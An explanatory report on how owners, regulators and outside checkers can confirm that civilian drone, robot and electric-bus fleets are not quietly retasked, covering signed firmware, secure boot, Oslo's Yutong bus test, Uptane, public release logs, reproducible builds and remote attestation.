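# Verifying that civilian drone and robot fleets cannot be quietly retasked for harm

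## What does it mean to retask a fleet quietly, and what would count as a guarantee?

Civilian drones, delivery robots and connected vehicles often work in fleets, which are groups of many machines of one or a few models that a company manages through shared software and servers. Software determines most of what these machines do, and the maker can usually replace it after the sale. Retasking a fleet means using it for a purpose that the sale or licence did not cover. Retasking is quiet if the owner, the regulator or the public would not notice it before it caused harm. The owner may be the one retasking the fleet, and this is still quiet if the regulator or the public would not notice.

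Most retasking is innocent. A farmer might lend a crop-survey drone to a search party, or a courier firm might take on a new district. Makers also need to be able to alter machines already in use so they can fix security flaws. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2021) list new functions and changed behaviour among the normal reasons for an update in *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things*, a reference document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Freezing every machine as sold would block retasking that depends on altering them, but it would also leave every flaw discovered later unfixed. A useful measure has to allow wanted changes and block, or at least expose, unwanted ones.

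Civilian drone fleets are getting large. Zipline, a US drone-delivery company, wants approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson (Walsh, 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*). Uber aims for a million a day by 2029 (Daleo, 2026, *Uber's Drone Delivery Bet*). Part 108, the US rule meant to make such flights routine, covers drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed it in August 2025 and is legally required to finish it by 7 December 2026. On 3 December it was still under federal review (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

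### The parts of a fleet

Suppose a company delivers groceries and prescriptions over one city with 1,000 drones of a single model, which it bought from a maker in another country and operates itself. The company would be too large for the simpler of the two licences in the proposed Part 108, because the law firm Pillsbury notes that the permit for package delivery would be limited to 100 drones. It would need a full operating certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight. The FAA, at least, would then have standing to ask questions as an outside checker, meaning anyone who wants assurance other than the maker and the operator.

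Each drone has a flight controller, a small computer that reads the sensors and drives the motors. PX4's *Basic Concepts*, the beginner's guide to an open-source autopilot, describes the rest of the system. Every automatic mode needs a source of position, such as a satellite-navigation receiver. A second "companion" computer may handle vision and networking. The gripper that holds the parcel plugs into the flight controller's outputs, and a mission can trigger it automatically. On the ground, staff use control software to plan missions, watch flights and set geofences, which are software boundaries that warn or stop a machine when it enters a forbidden area. They can also change a mission during flight.

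A mission is a list of places, heights and actions, such as flying to an address, lowering a parcel and returning. It is data that the drone's software carries out, and it changes far more often than the software does. If each of the 1,000 drones makes 20 trips a day, the company issues 20,000 missions daily, but perhaps only a few software updates a year. People can study each update before it goes out, but there are too many missions for people to read.

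*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) divides a drone system into hardware, software, network link, ground station and cloud. In the invented fleet, the cloud behind the ground station consists of the company's dispatch system, which turns orders into missions, and the maker's update server, which holds new software. One firm may well run both, in which case a single set of passwords gives access to both.

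### How a maker changes a machine it has already sold

Firmware is the software stored in a machine to run its motors, sensors and radios. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot project, defines it as "the code running on the controller" and invites owners to pick the version that suits their vehicle and mission. One drone may contain several pieces of firmware because it has several small processors.

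People can keep track of firmware with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so two people can check that they hold the same software by comparing hashes. A digital signature also identifies the signer. The maker calculates the hash of the new firmware and combines it with a secret key to make the signature. The drone, which holds the matching public key, recalculates the hash and checks the signature against it. If the check succeeds, the file is exactly the one that the key-holder signed. The check doesn't cover what the firmware does, so harmful firmware with a valid signature also passes.

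An over-the-air update uses these tools to install firmware sent over a radio or mobile network. In the design that Moran and colleagues describe, the firmware's author also prepares a manifest, a protected description of the file that includes a sequence number and the models it fits. A server announces the new version and later records which machines have installed it. Each machine downloads the firmware and manifest, then checks that the signer has permission, that the file is intact, that it fits this model, and that it is no older than what is already running. The machine then restarts, and a small start-up program checks the firmware again before running it.

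The manufacturer typically decides whose signatures a machine will accept, and installs the public keys in it. In the standard design, an update's author cannot push it out alone because the fleet's operator has to trigger it, but the document describing the design allows that some manufacturers will keep full control of the process. It also calls an update "essentially authorized remote code execution", meaning that the design permits whoever holds the key and the server to change the fleet. This is not unique to drones. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) reports that Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, found in tests that the maker of one Chinese electric bus had direct digital access to each vehicle for updates.

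### Four parties and three routes

Four parties could retask the 1,000 drones. The owner keeps them in its depots and sends them out every day. The maker wrote the firmware and may hold the only signing key. An intruder might gain the access of someone authorised to use the fleet. A second-hand buyer may acquire some of the drones, perhaps in another country and for work the original licence didn't cover.

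The maker might act on its own account or under orders. The second possibility is behind much recent US policy. In *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), a call for comments on a possible rule about drones, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China and Russia can use their political and legal systems to "co-opt private entities for national interests". This argument is about what a government could make a company do, not evidence that one has done it, and it applies to any state with legal power over a manufacturer. The good character of the invented fleet's maker is therefore a weaker assurance than a buyer might hope.

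A party can retask a fleet by changing its software, changing only its mission, or adding hardware. None of these involves a fault in the product. PX4 describes loading firmware, planning missions and connecting payloads as ordinary steps in setting up and using a vehicle. The table shows what each party could change in the example.

| Party | Software | Mission | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Only versions that the maker has signed, unless the drones accept other software | Any drone, any day | Any drone in its depots |
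| Maker, alone or under orders | All 1,000 drones or a chosen few, through the update server | Any drone, if missions pass through the maker's cloud; otherwise only indirectly, through software | Any drone, before delivery or during repair |
| Intruder | Whatever a misused key or account allows | Whatever a misused account allows | Little, without reaching the drones in person |
| Later buyer | As for the owner, with the added option of refusing all further updates | Any drone it has bought | Any drone it has bought |

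The owner can most easily retask a fleet by changing its mission, which needs nobody else's key or consent. The maker can most easily do so through software, and can target a chosen few machines. In the design of Moran and colleagues, the server can select which machines qualify for an update, which is useful when models differ. But 990 drones could then run the approved firmware while ten ran something else, so even a thorough inspection of one drone would reveal little about the fleet. An inspector who examined 50 drones at random would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding none of the ten. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would require examining roughly 260.

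A single measure may cover only a few of the parties who could retask a fleet and the routes they could use. A signature check, for example, keeps an intruder who lacks the key from installing altered firmware, but it doesn't stop the maker, who has the key. It also doesn't restrict the owner's choice of mission or prevent someone from mounting new equipment under the drone, which needs no signature. Even for software, the protection depends on which computers the check covers. PX4 lets software on a companion computer override the flight modes built into the autopilot, so a check on the flight controller alone would miss part of what steers the drone.

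Legal measures have similar gaps. *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the duties that the proposed Part 108 would place on operators, makers and the data services that coordinate flights. Operators would have to limit staff access to what each job requires and withdraw it from former employees. Makers would have to protect their drones against "Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions", which include malware and tampering in the software supply chain. These duties are reasonable, but they mostly address intruders. An owner who uses its own password to send its drones on a different mission has made no unauthorised interaction. It may have breached its licence, but enforcement depends on somebody finding out. Restrictions on suppliers leave a different gap. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission barred new foreign-made robot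 models from sales authorisation, partly for fear that someone could "remotely commandeer" them (FCC (2026)), but this did not restrict the missions a domestic owner could choose.

### Three strengths of guarantee

The strongest guarantee a measure can offer is prevention, meaning that the unwanted change cannot take effect as long as stated assumptions hold, such as the signing key still being secret. Detection before harm is weaker, because the change can take effect, but someone with the power to intervene learns of it in time. Proof after harm is weaker still. It provides evidence good enough to establish what happened and who was responsible. It cannot undo the harm, but it may deter a party that expects to be identified and has something to lose, which describes a global manufacturer better than an anonymous intruder.

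How useful detection is depends on how the fleet is retasked. Altered firmware may sit on the drones for days or weeks before anyone uses it, and a checker who compares hashes during that time can still ground the fleet. An altered mission may leave only the few minutes of a delivery flight to respond, so a checker must already be monitoring the flight and be able to recall the drone without going through the party that sent it.

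The incident-reporting rule in the proposed Part 108 shows the limits of the weakest kind of guarantee. Crowell & Moring explain that an operator would have to tell the FAA about a loss of control, or about unauthorised access to its drones or networks, within 96 hours of the incident, regardless of when the operator discovered it. That is workable for an accident or an obvious break-in, but with quiet retasking the deadline may pass before anyone notices. And if the operator is the culprit, the rule relies on it to report itself, which it has every reason not to do.

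### Who can confirm it

A guarantee can be sound and still be of little use to outsiders who cannot check it. The maker of the 1,000 drones may know that only two of its engineers can reach the signing key, that both must approve each release, and that the firmware contains no hidden function. But the city, the FAA and the government of a country that later imports the drones have only the company's word for this. The same problem arose after the Oslo bus test, when the manufacturer, Yutong, replied that it updates vehicles only with the operator's explicit approval (Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). Others would need some independent means to confirm that claim.

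Advice to buyers mixes the two kinds of assurance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government body, suggests asking whether a drone's maker follows secure design practices, which the maker can answer with its own marketing material. It also suggests asking for evidence that an outsider can examine: an independent vulnerability assessment, a list of all software components, and a copy of the source code (the software as programmers write it) for the buyer's own staff to analyse. Even if that code is clean, the buyer needs separate evidence that the drones in use run firmware built from it.

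Some protections make outside checking harder. Moran and colleagues allow makers to encrypt firmware so that only the intended machines can read it, since attackers often begin by studying a copy. But this also prevents a regulator's laboratory from reading the firmware, unless the maker agrees to share the contents.

A guarantee for the hypothetical fleet therefore has to be specific enough to check, which "the drones are secure" is not. A checkable guarantee would be "Nobody without the maker's signing key can change the flight firmware on any of the 1,000 drones, and the FAA can confirm this without relying on the maker." This specifies who is excluded, which route is closed to them, how strong the protection is, and who checks it. It doesn't cover the maker, the missions the drones are given, or any hardware added to them. Enabling the FAA to confirm the guarantee independently is also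 much harder than restricting firmware changes to those with the key.

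## Does signed firmware keep unwanted software off the machines?

Signed firmware can help block software from anyone without the maker's key. Checking the signature only when an update arrives isn't quite enough, because someone might load different software through a cable or alter a file after installation. Many makers therefore add secure boot, a start-up process in which a machine checks each piece of software for a valid signature before running it.

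### How a machine checks its own software

The details differ between chips, but secure boot usually goes like this:

1. When the machine gets power, its processor runs a short program that the chipmaker built permanently into the silicon.
2. This program reads the machine maker's public key, or a hash of it, from a part of the chip that accepts data only once. The maker wrote the key there in the factory, so later software cannot replace it.
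3. With that key, the program checks the signature on the bootloader, the software that finds and starts the main firmware.
4. The bootloader checks the main firmware in the same way. A drone with a full operating system may have several more stages, each of which checks the next.
5. The machine compares the firmware's version number with a number in protected memory that can only increase. It refuses an older version even if the signature is valid.
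6. If any check fails, the machine doesn't run the file. It may stop altogether or start from a spare copy of approved software.

Firmware signatures normally don't expire, so makers include the version check to stop an intruder from reinstalling a genuine old release that has a known flaw. The check also prevents owners from returning to an earlier version if a new one does something unwelcome.

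Everything depends on the permanent program and the key beside it. If that program has a flaw, the maker cannot repair it with an update. Nor does the protection reach a companion computer that lacks secure boot. (Some machines add measured boot, which records what ran so that the machine can report it later.)

An outside laboratory can test some of this without the maker's help by buying one of the drones and trying to install an altered firmware file. If the drone blocks the file, the result is useful but applies only to that drone, that file and that installation route. Researchers have defeated the firmware protections on some commercial drones and published their work.

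### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that a key-holder approved the file, not that the file is harmless or that the key-holder knew what was in it. In 2020 it emerged that intruders had broken into the system that the US company SolarWinds used to build its network-management software and had added hidden code before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the resulting update, and their signature checks worked as designed in accepting it because the signature was valid.

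Keys can also leak. In 2023 intruders stole and published firmware-signing keys from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. A leak is hard to fix when the matching public key is stored in memory that can be written only once. Some chips have room for several keys, so the maker can retire the leaked one and switch to the next, but if a chip has room for only one, the maker may have to replace the hardware.

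Careful makers keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files without revealing the key. They may also keep the device off any network and require two people to approve each signature. An auditor can watch a signing and read the device's records. But no test can show that no other copy of the key exists, so outsiders have to rely on the maker's procedures and honesty to know who else could sign.

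### Closed firmware and open autopilots

On most commercial drones, the owner does not hold the signing key. DJI, the Chinese company that makes more drones than anyone else, does not publish the source code of its flight controllers, and drone owners are meant to install only the firmware it releases. A regulator worried about misuse by owners may welcome this restriction, but it offers no protection against misuse by DJI, whose software the regulator cannot easily read.

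Unlike closed, signed firmware, PX4 and ArduPilot let anyone read the code, change it and load the result. This makes it harder for the projects to hide a function in the code, but easy for an owner to add one. An owner who wants to retask a fleet through software often has no signature check to bypass.

A maker who builds a product on open code can still restrict which firmware it runs. ArduPilot offers signed start-up as an option, and whoever prepares the vehicle chooses which public keys it will accept. ArduPilot uses version 3 of the GNU General Public License, under which a company that sells a consumer product must give buyers whatever they need to install modified versions, including keys. That duty doesn't cover products meant only for businesses. PX4's licence has no such condition, so a company may sell a PX4 drone that accepts only the company's signed firmware. A checker therefore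 learns little about who controls a particular machine from the label "open source" and needs to know whose public key is in the chip.

### The Oslo bus test

Even with secure boot, the maker can retask the whole fleet by signing an update. Few customers have tried to find out how far this access reaches, but Ruter did so for its Oslo buses in the summer of 2025. Its test is relevant to drones, which get their updates in much the same way.

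In *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Ruter describes taking two buses into an isolated space inside a mountain. One was new and came from Yutong, the Chinese maker, while the other was three years old and came from VDL, a Dutch one. Møller writes in *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* that the site blocked all radio communication, so engineers could examine the buses without outside interference. They wanted to know whether the buses could spy on people and whether the supplier's digital access could affect how they ran.

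The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, but the Yutong bus could. Yutong could reach the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, so Ruter concluded that the company could, in theory, stop the bus or put it out of service. The bus's security also depended on a third company, because Yutong is a customer of a Chinese software-update platform in which experts found vulnerabilities. The platform's provider has since dealt with them.

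Ruter established that there was a route to an important system. It is reasonable to infer that a command sent along that route would immobilise the bus, but Ruter did not report switching one off. The opening of the Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) overstates the evidence by saying a test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", although the same article later quotes Ruter's "in theory".

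The testers also found that the cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out, and that nobody could drive the buses remotely. Møller adds that Ruter found no evidence of anyone misusing the access. Movia, a Danish transport company, told the Associated Press that Norwegian advisers had said at a conference that the findings showed neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This can be consistent with Ruter's account, because cutting a vehicle's power takes much less access than steering it.

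In August 2026, Viseth reported in *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* that data from the test bus meant for storage in Germany had also ended up in China.

### Yutong's reply

Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus, the company said that the bus's communication unit had no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates affected only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. In routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025), Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, says that the maker cannot change or slow a bus without the owner's involvement.

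Much of this rebuts a claim Ruter did not make, since Ruter agreed that nobody could drive the bus remotely. They disagree about power. Ruter found a connection to the battery and power-supply controls, while Yutong maintained that its updates did not touch vehicle control at all. A demonstration on a bus could settle this. On data storage, Viseth's report gives some reason to prefer measurement to assurances, though the same data can be stored in both Frankfurt and China.

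Pelican also pointed out that Yutong's European buses comply with UN Regulations 155 and 156, which cover vehicle cybersecurity and software updates. This is consistent with what Ruter found. Singapore's Ministry of Transport, in *Maintenance, Performance Optimisation and Control Deactivations of Electric Public Bus Fleets* (2026), says the rules require makers to ensure that updates are "secure, authenticated, traceable and recoverable". The regulations help to keep out updates from impostors, but an update that Yutong itself signs and sends is authenticated.

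### Ruter's countermeasures

Ruter was fairly optimistic about its own buses. The Yutong's internal systems have few links with one another, and the critical ones have a single way in and out, which makes the bus easy to cut off. Ruter said it was developing firewalls to keep control local and would set stricter security requirements for future purchases. It was also introducing a delay on incoming signals so it could study an update before it reached the bus.

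Delaying updates helps because it stops the maker from acting on every bus at a time it chooses. Reading the updates is harder. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, an article from a Norwegian transport-technology association, point out that the maker controls the update process and encrypts it. A customer who delays an encrypted update may learn only that it arrived and when.

Pelican had suggested that an operator who disliked over-the-air updates could simply unplug the SIM card, with no effect on how the bus drove. Breivik and Tjomsland reply that nobody demonstrated this in Ruter's test, where the testers only proposed isolating the communication module as a possible measure. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals do not depend on the SIM card, and a maker could hide a second, embedded SIM in a chip. Breivik and Tjomsland expected further tests in the autumn of 2026.

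Ruter's experts compared the present functions of its buses to those of a 2016 car and said the risk would grow with driver assistance and autonomy. That warning applies more strongly to drones than to the buses, because a delivery drone already has no driver and its firmware controls every motor.

### What other authorities did

Several bus fleets receive software updates without using the manufacturer's radio link. The ACT Legislative Assembly's *Answer to question on notice* (2025) records that over-the-air updates had never been enabled on Canberra's Yutong buses, and that the public operator installs software itself in a controlled setting. England had just over 600 Yutong buses. In Britain, Pelican had moved to in-person updates earlier in 2025.

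British officials took longer to reach a view. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that officials had confirmed a security flaw in the buses. The minister replied that the department was still looking into it, according to Westminster Brief's record of the debate. By May the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, was telling MPs that the update arrangements met the government's expectations, based partly on assessments by the national vehicle-approval agency. Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), quotes the letter as requiring that updates take place in a workshop or garage and "are not undertaken remotely".

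Singapore went furthest. Authorised staff update its public electric buses at the depot through a wired connection, and only after the Land Transport Authority has verified the update's purpose and approved it. The government sees this as temporary because over-the-air updates fix security flaws sooner, and it is studying how to move to them safely.

These rules give someone other than the maker a veto over when updates are installed, but the maker still writes and signs the software. A harmful function in an update would reach the machine whether the update came by cable or by radio. Checking an update's stated purpose is also weaker than checking its contents, so the more interesting part of Singapore's response may be the independent technical assessments it has ordered to test the makers' assurances that they cannot send remote commands. Only the regulator will see the results, and everyone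 else will have to trust it. In *Independent Testing to Verify Cybersecurity Capabilities of Electric Public Bus Manufacturer* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Transport cites the security implications of publishing the results.

Denmark's Movia relied on documents to assess its Chinese-made buses. It ran 469 of them, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*, and began by reviewing its own and its contractors' risk assessments. In September 2026 it released an assessment by the consultancy EY, which gave it no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as the greater cybersecurity risk. Yutong scored 100 per cent for documented alignment on software updates. But EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review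 Security*. A maker with good procedures would be expected to get a perfect score on paper whether or not it keeps the access that Ruter described. Movia still planned to ask for clearer contract terms on remote access and updates.

Norway, where this started, was still gathering evidence in late 2026. In May the transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) told the national roads administration to study technical safeguards for buses, including whether buses could run for long periods without a network connection, and to report by 1 February 2027. The ministry's order, *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026), says a lack of knowledge makes it hard to judge whether such measures are feasible. In August the ministry issued a consultation paper, mostly about purchasing. That paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026),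 treats a maker's direct access as a possible weakness of all modern buses, whatever their origin or fuel. The ministry thinks Chinese actors are unlikely to attack Chinese vehicle brands directly, but it does not rule out attacks on the Norwegian fleet.

### Splitting the power to update

Limiting the maker's access to its machines works tolerably for buses, which return to a depot every night and have a transport authority to oversee them, but it works poorly for drones scattered among thousands of owners. Security researchers have worked on a different approach, in which the update system limits what any one key-holder can do.

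The best-developed version for vehicles is Uptane, a public framework that New York University, the University of Michigan and Southwest Research Institute created for cars with US government funding. It uses two servers to separate decisions that ordinary update servers combine. The director selects the firmware for each vehicle. The image repository holds signed descriptions of all approved firmware, and the maker can keep the repository's most important keys offline. A vehicle that carries out the full check installs a file only if the information from both servers matches. An intruder who takes over the director can therefore choose among approved files but cannot add a new one.

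Each server's records also depend on four roles with different keys:

- The root role sets out which keys are valid for the other roles.
- The targets role signs the hashes of firmware files.
- The snapshot role fixes which lists belong together, so that nobody can mix old and new ones.
- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of what is current, so that a vehicle can notice if someone is withholding updates.

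The maker can set a threshold for any role, such as three signatures from five key-holders. A thief then has to steal three keys, and one disloyal employee cannot meet the threshold alone. The threshold protects much less against the maker itself. If all five key-holders work for the maker, a government that can give the maker orders can obtain all five signatures. A threshold restrains the maker only if someone outside the company holds a key that every release needs, and Uptane does not require that.

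An outside checker with access to the signed records could confirm the threshold and count the signatures on each release, but could not tell from the records whether five keys were held by five people or kept together in one place. Suppliers to the car industry have adopted Uptane, as has Toradex, a Swiss maker of small industrial computers, but there is no well-known public example of a drone or delivery-robot maker using it. Cost and weight may be part of the reason. In *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues argue that limits on size, weight and power keep small drones from using many conventional defences, and that manufacturers have no common standard for securing these systems. Uptane allows very small processors to run a lighter check that looks only at the director's list, but they then lose some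 of the benefit of having two servers.

### Publishing every release

A public log lists the hashes of all released firmware. The maker can add entries, but nobody can remove them unnoticed. The maker can still sign any firmware it likes, but the log makes it difficult to do so in secret.

The log's operator combines the entries' hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one hash represents the entire list. Changing any entry changes this final hash. To prove that a particular file is among a million entries, the operator has to supply only about 20 hashes, because doubling 1 twenty times gives just over a million. A drone can check that many in an instant before it installs an update.

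Suppose the 1,000 delivery drones refuse any firmware that comes without proof that its hash is in the public log. The maker can still prepare a special version for ten of them, but its hash must appear in the log, where a customer or regulator can see it and ask what the version is for. An update that removes the check would need a log entry too. A dishonest log operator might show the drones one log and the public another. Designers guard against this with witnesses, independent parties who confirm that the log has only grown and then sign its final hash.

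Anyone can check a log of this kind without special access or permission, which is true of few other measures for closed firmware. But someone has to watch the log and know which entries to expect, which is difficult if the maker issues dozens of regional variants. The log also exposes only unusual versions, so a harmful function in the ordinary release that goes to all 1,000 drones would look like any other entry.

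In 2023, Google announced a public log of its Pixel phone software that owners can use to check that their phone runs a published release. No drone or robot maker is publicly known to run an equivalent log.

### Rebuilding the firmware from its source

Someone has to read the common version to judge it, and source code is far easier to read than finished firmware. But it is hard to confirm that the firmware came from that source code. A program called a compiler turns source code into firmware, and two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files because the tools add details such as the date or a folder name. The files' hashes then differ completely, and neither person can tell whether the difference is harmless or a hidden addition.

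A reproducible build removes these accidental differences. Anyone who uses the same source and the same tools gets an identical file, apart from the signature, which the maker adds afterwards. If a laboratory's hash matches the official release's, the firmware came from the source the laboratory read. Comparing an independent build with the official one would have caught the SolarWinds intrusion, because the added code was in the product but not in the source its programmers kept.

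Firmware that matches a fresh build of the reviewed source can still be harmful, because reviewers miss things and a corrupted compiler would put the same hidden code into both copies. But without a match, even a thorough review may not apply to the software actually in use. Britain had this problem with Huawei. A centre in England examined the source code of the Chinese company's telecoms equipment for years, but in 2018 its oversight board reported that the centre could not trace that code through to the software running in British networks.

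Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, can now reproduce the great majority of its software packages from source. Anyone can try to do the same for PX4 and ArduPilot today, because the source code and tools are public. It takes some skill, and success depends on using the same versions and settings as the project did. Outsiders cannot attempt this for a closed drone unless the maker shares its source, and makers who do so will generally share it with a laboratory or a government under a confidentiality agreement. No large maker of closed drones or delivery robots is known to offer a build that the public can reproduce.

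## Can a machine prove to a distant checker what software it is running?

Remote attestation lets a drone with suitable security hardware send a distant computer good evidence of the software it started with. Secure boot alone gives outsiders no evidence of what the machine ran, and a reproducible build cannot show whether the drones in service run the rebuilt file.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, give the usual names for the parties:

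- The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, such as a drone.
- The verifier judges the evidence, mainly by comparing it with reference values, which are the hashes of approved software.
- The relying party uses the verifier's verdict to decide something, such as whether the drone may take off.

Someone also has to supply the reference values and vouch that the drone's security hardware reports accurately. Birkholz and colleagues expect that the manufacturer will typically do both. One organisation can take several roles, so the manufacturer might also run the verifier, in which case the FAA would receive the manufacturer's assessment of its own drones.

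The Internet Engineering Task Force published RFC 9334 as an informational document, not a formal standard. It describes an architecture but does not specify message formats, so two products that follow it may still be unable to work together.

### One exchange

Suppose an independent laboratory runs the verifier on the FAA's behalf and wants to check one of the 1,000 delivery drones. The exchange would follow a pattern that Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, call challenge-response:

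1. The laboratory's server generates a long random number and sends it to the drone as a challenge.
2. A protected part of the drone gathers measurements of the software. Each measurement is a hash of a file or an area of memory.
3. The protected part signs the measurements and the random number together, with a secret key that the drone's ordinary software cannot read.
4. The server checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
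5. The server reports the verdict to the FAA.

Without the random number, a drone with altered firmware could send a genuine answer it saved before the alteration. Using a new random number for each check prevents this, but shows only that the signature is new. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have taken the measurements long before it signed them, for example when it started up.

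The protected part is often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and does simple cryptography. Smaller devices can use simpler hardware. In SMART, a research design, permanent memory holds both the attestation program and the key, and the hardware allows access to the key only while the processor runs that program.

Some schemes use no special hardware and instead time the machine's answer, on the theory that hiding an alteration takes extra time. Banks and colleagues note that these schemes often need a direct link between the two devices and assume that the machine gets no outside help during the check. Neither condition suits a drone on a mobile network, where delays vary from one second to the next.

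### Why one altered stage changes the result

The verifier needs evidence about every stage of the drone's start-up. In measured boot, each stage measures the next one before starting it and adds the measurement to a register in the TPM. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, give the rule for updating the register:

new value = H(old value followed by the new measurement)

H is a hash function. For a drone with three stages after the permanent start-up program, and a register that begins at zero, the calculation runs:

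- V₁ = H(0 followed by the bootloader's hash)
- V₂ = H(V₁ followed by the operating system's hash)
- V₃ = H(V₂ followed by the flight software's hash)

The drone signs V₃. If someone has altered the operating system, its hash changes, and so does V₂. V₃ is computed partly from V₂, so it changes too, even if the flight software is the same.

The altered operating system can't hide the change, because the bootloader recorded its hash before it ran, and software can add to the register but can't write a chosen value into it. To get the register back to the expected V₃, it would have to find a false measurement that produces exactly that value, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern hash function. Restarting the drone clears the register, but measurement then begins again from the first stage.

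The verifier can't tell from V₃ alone which stage changed, so machines usually send the list of separate measurements too. The verifier then repeats the calculation to confirm that the list produces the signed value.

No earlier stage measures the permanent start-up program. The verifier has to take it on trust, normally because the manufacturer vouches for it.

### One drone fails and another passes

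Suppose the laboratory checks all 1,000 drones before the day's first deliveries, and someone has installed altered firmware on one of them. That drone's bootloader measures the altered file, and the signed value matches none of the reference values, so the company can keep the drone on the ground. The laboratory doesn't need to know what the alteration does, or even suspect that there is one.

Attestation is especially useful if a party has changed only a few machines, because a random sample could miss all of them. The laboratory can instead check every drone with 1,000 short exchanges.

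A second drone has approved firmware but a new mission file, which sends it somewhere the company's licence doesn't cover. This drone passes the check because its evidence accurately shows that the firmware is exactly what the maker released. That firmware is designed to fly the drone to any destination in the mission file.

The laboratory could also ask for a hash of the mission, but it would have no reference value to compare it with, because nearly every mission is new. Somebody would have to approve each mission before its hash could serve as a reference. Without that approval, a changed hash might mean only that the drone had a new delivery to make. Settings pose a milder version of the same problem because drones often store them as data outside the firmware.

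Research on fleets has mostly not addressed this gap. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compared 40 schemes for attesting groups of machines. All but six measured only the memory that holds the program's instructions.

### Checking a whole fleet

The work of attesting machines one at a time grows in proportion to their number. This need not be a problem for the delivery company, because its drones each have a network connection and return to a depot, and an ordinary server could easily handle 1,000 exchanges. Schemes that attest a whole fleet together are more useful for machines that can communicate only with nearby ones, such as robots in a mine or drones that relay messages to one another.

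The first such scheme was *SEDA*, published by Asokan, Brasser and colleagues in 2015. The fleet's operator gives each device a key and a certificate for its approved software. Each device records what software its neighbours should be running. The verifier then sends a challenge to any one device, which passes it to its neighbours, and they pass it on until the devices form a tree. Every device checks the ones directly below it and sends up two totals, the number of devices that reported and the number that passed. The device at the top signs the final totals. The verifier accepts the fleet only if every device reported and passed.

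The tree saves time because its branches work in parallel. If each device has up to four others below it, five levels below the top are enough for 1,000 devices and ten are enough for a million. Asokan and colleagues found this slow growth in simulations of up to 1,000,000 devices, but they did not run a real fleet.

The timings for single devices came from two research architectures not sold as finished chips, and some are estimates. An ordinary device with three neighbours would need about 0.6 seconds on the slower architecture and 0.01 seconds on the faster one. The device at the top would need about 58 seconds on the slower architecture and 0.4 seconds on the faster one, because it has to make a full digital signature.

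For very large fleets, Asokan and colleagues suggest checking a random sample. Above 100,000 devices, a sample of about 9 per cent gives 95 per cent confidence with a margin of one percentage point. That is enough to estimate how common a fault is, but it is a poor way to find a few deliberately chosen machines. If ten devices in 100,000 had altered firmware, a 9 per cent sample would miss all ten about 39 per cent of the time.

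SEDA also needs the devices to keep the same neighbours during the check, which flying drones may not do. *PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) does not use the tree. At a prearranged moment, every device measures itself and compares the result with a stored list of approved hashes. Each device also keeps a table with two bits for every device in the fleet, set to 10 for healthy, 00 for compromised and 11 for unknown. Devices repeatedly broadcast their tables and merge the ones they receive with a logical AND, which leaves a 1 only where both tables have a 1. Any real result therefore replaces "unknown", and "compromised" overrides "healthy". Eventually most devices hold nearly the same table, and the verifier can collect it from any healthy one. For 1,000 drones, the table would take 250 bytes.

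The performance figures for PADS come entirely from simulation. In a network of 8,196 moving devices, 95 per cent of the devices held results for 95 per cent of those within reach in under 70 seconds on average. Ambrosin and colleagues assumed that compromised devices took part like all the others. A device that did not take part would remain "unknown", and the verifier would have to decide whether to treat it as hostile or out of range. A delivery company can avoid that decision for drones on the ground by refusing to launch any that haven't reported.

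In *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017), each device measures itself on a schedule and stores each result with the time and a code that only the protected part of the device can calculate. The verifier collects the results later. Malicious software can delete or damage these records but cannot forge them, and a missing record is suspicious. The records can also expose software that has since removed itself, which a single check might miss, but only if a measurement happened while the software was present. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest measuring at irregular intervals that the software cannot predict.

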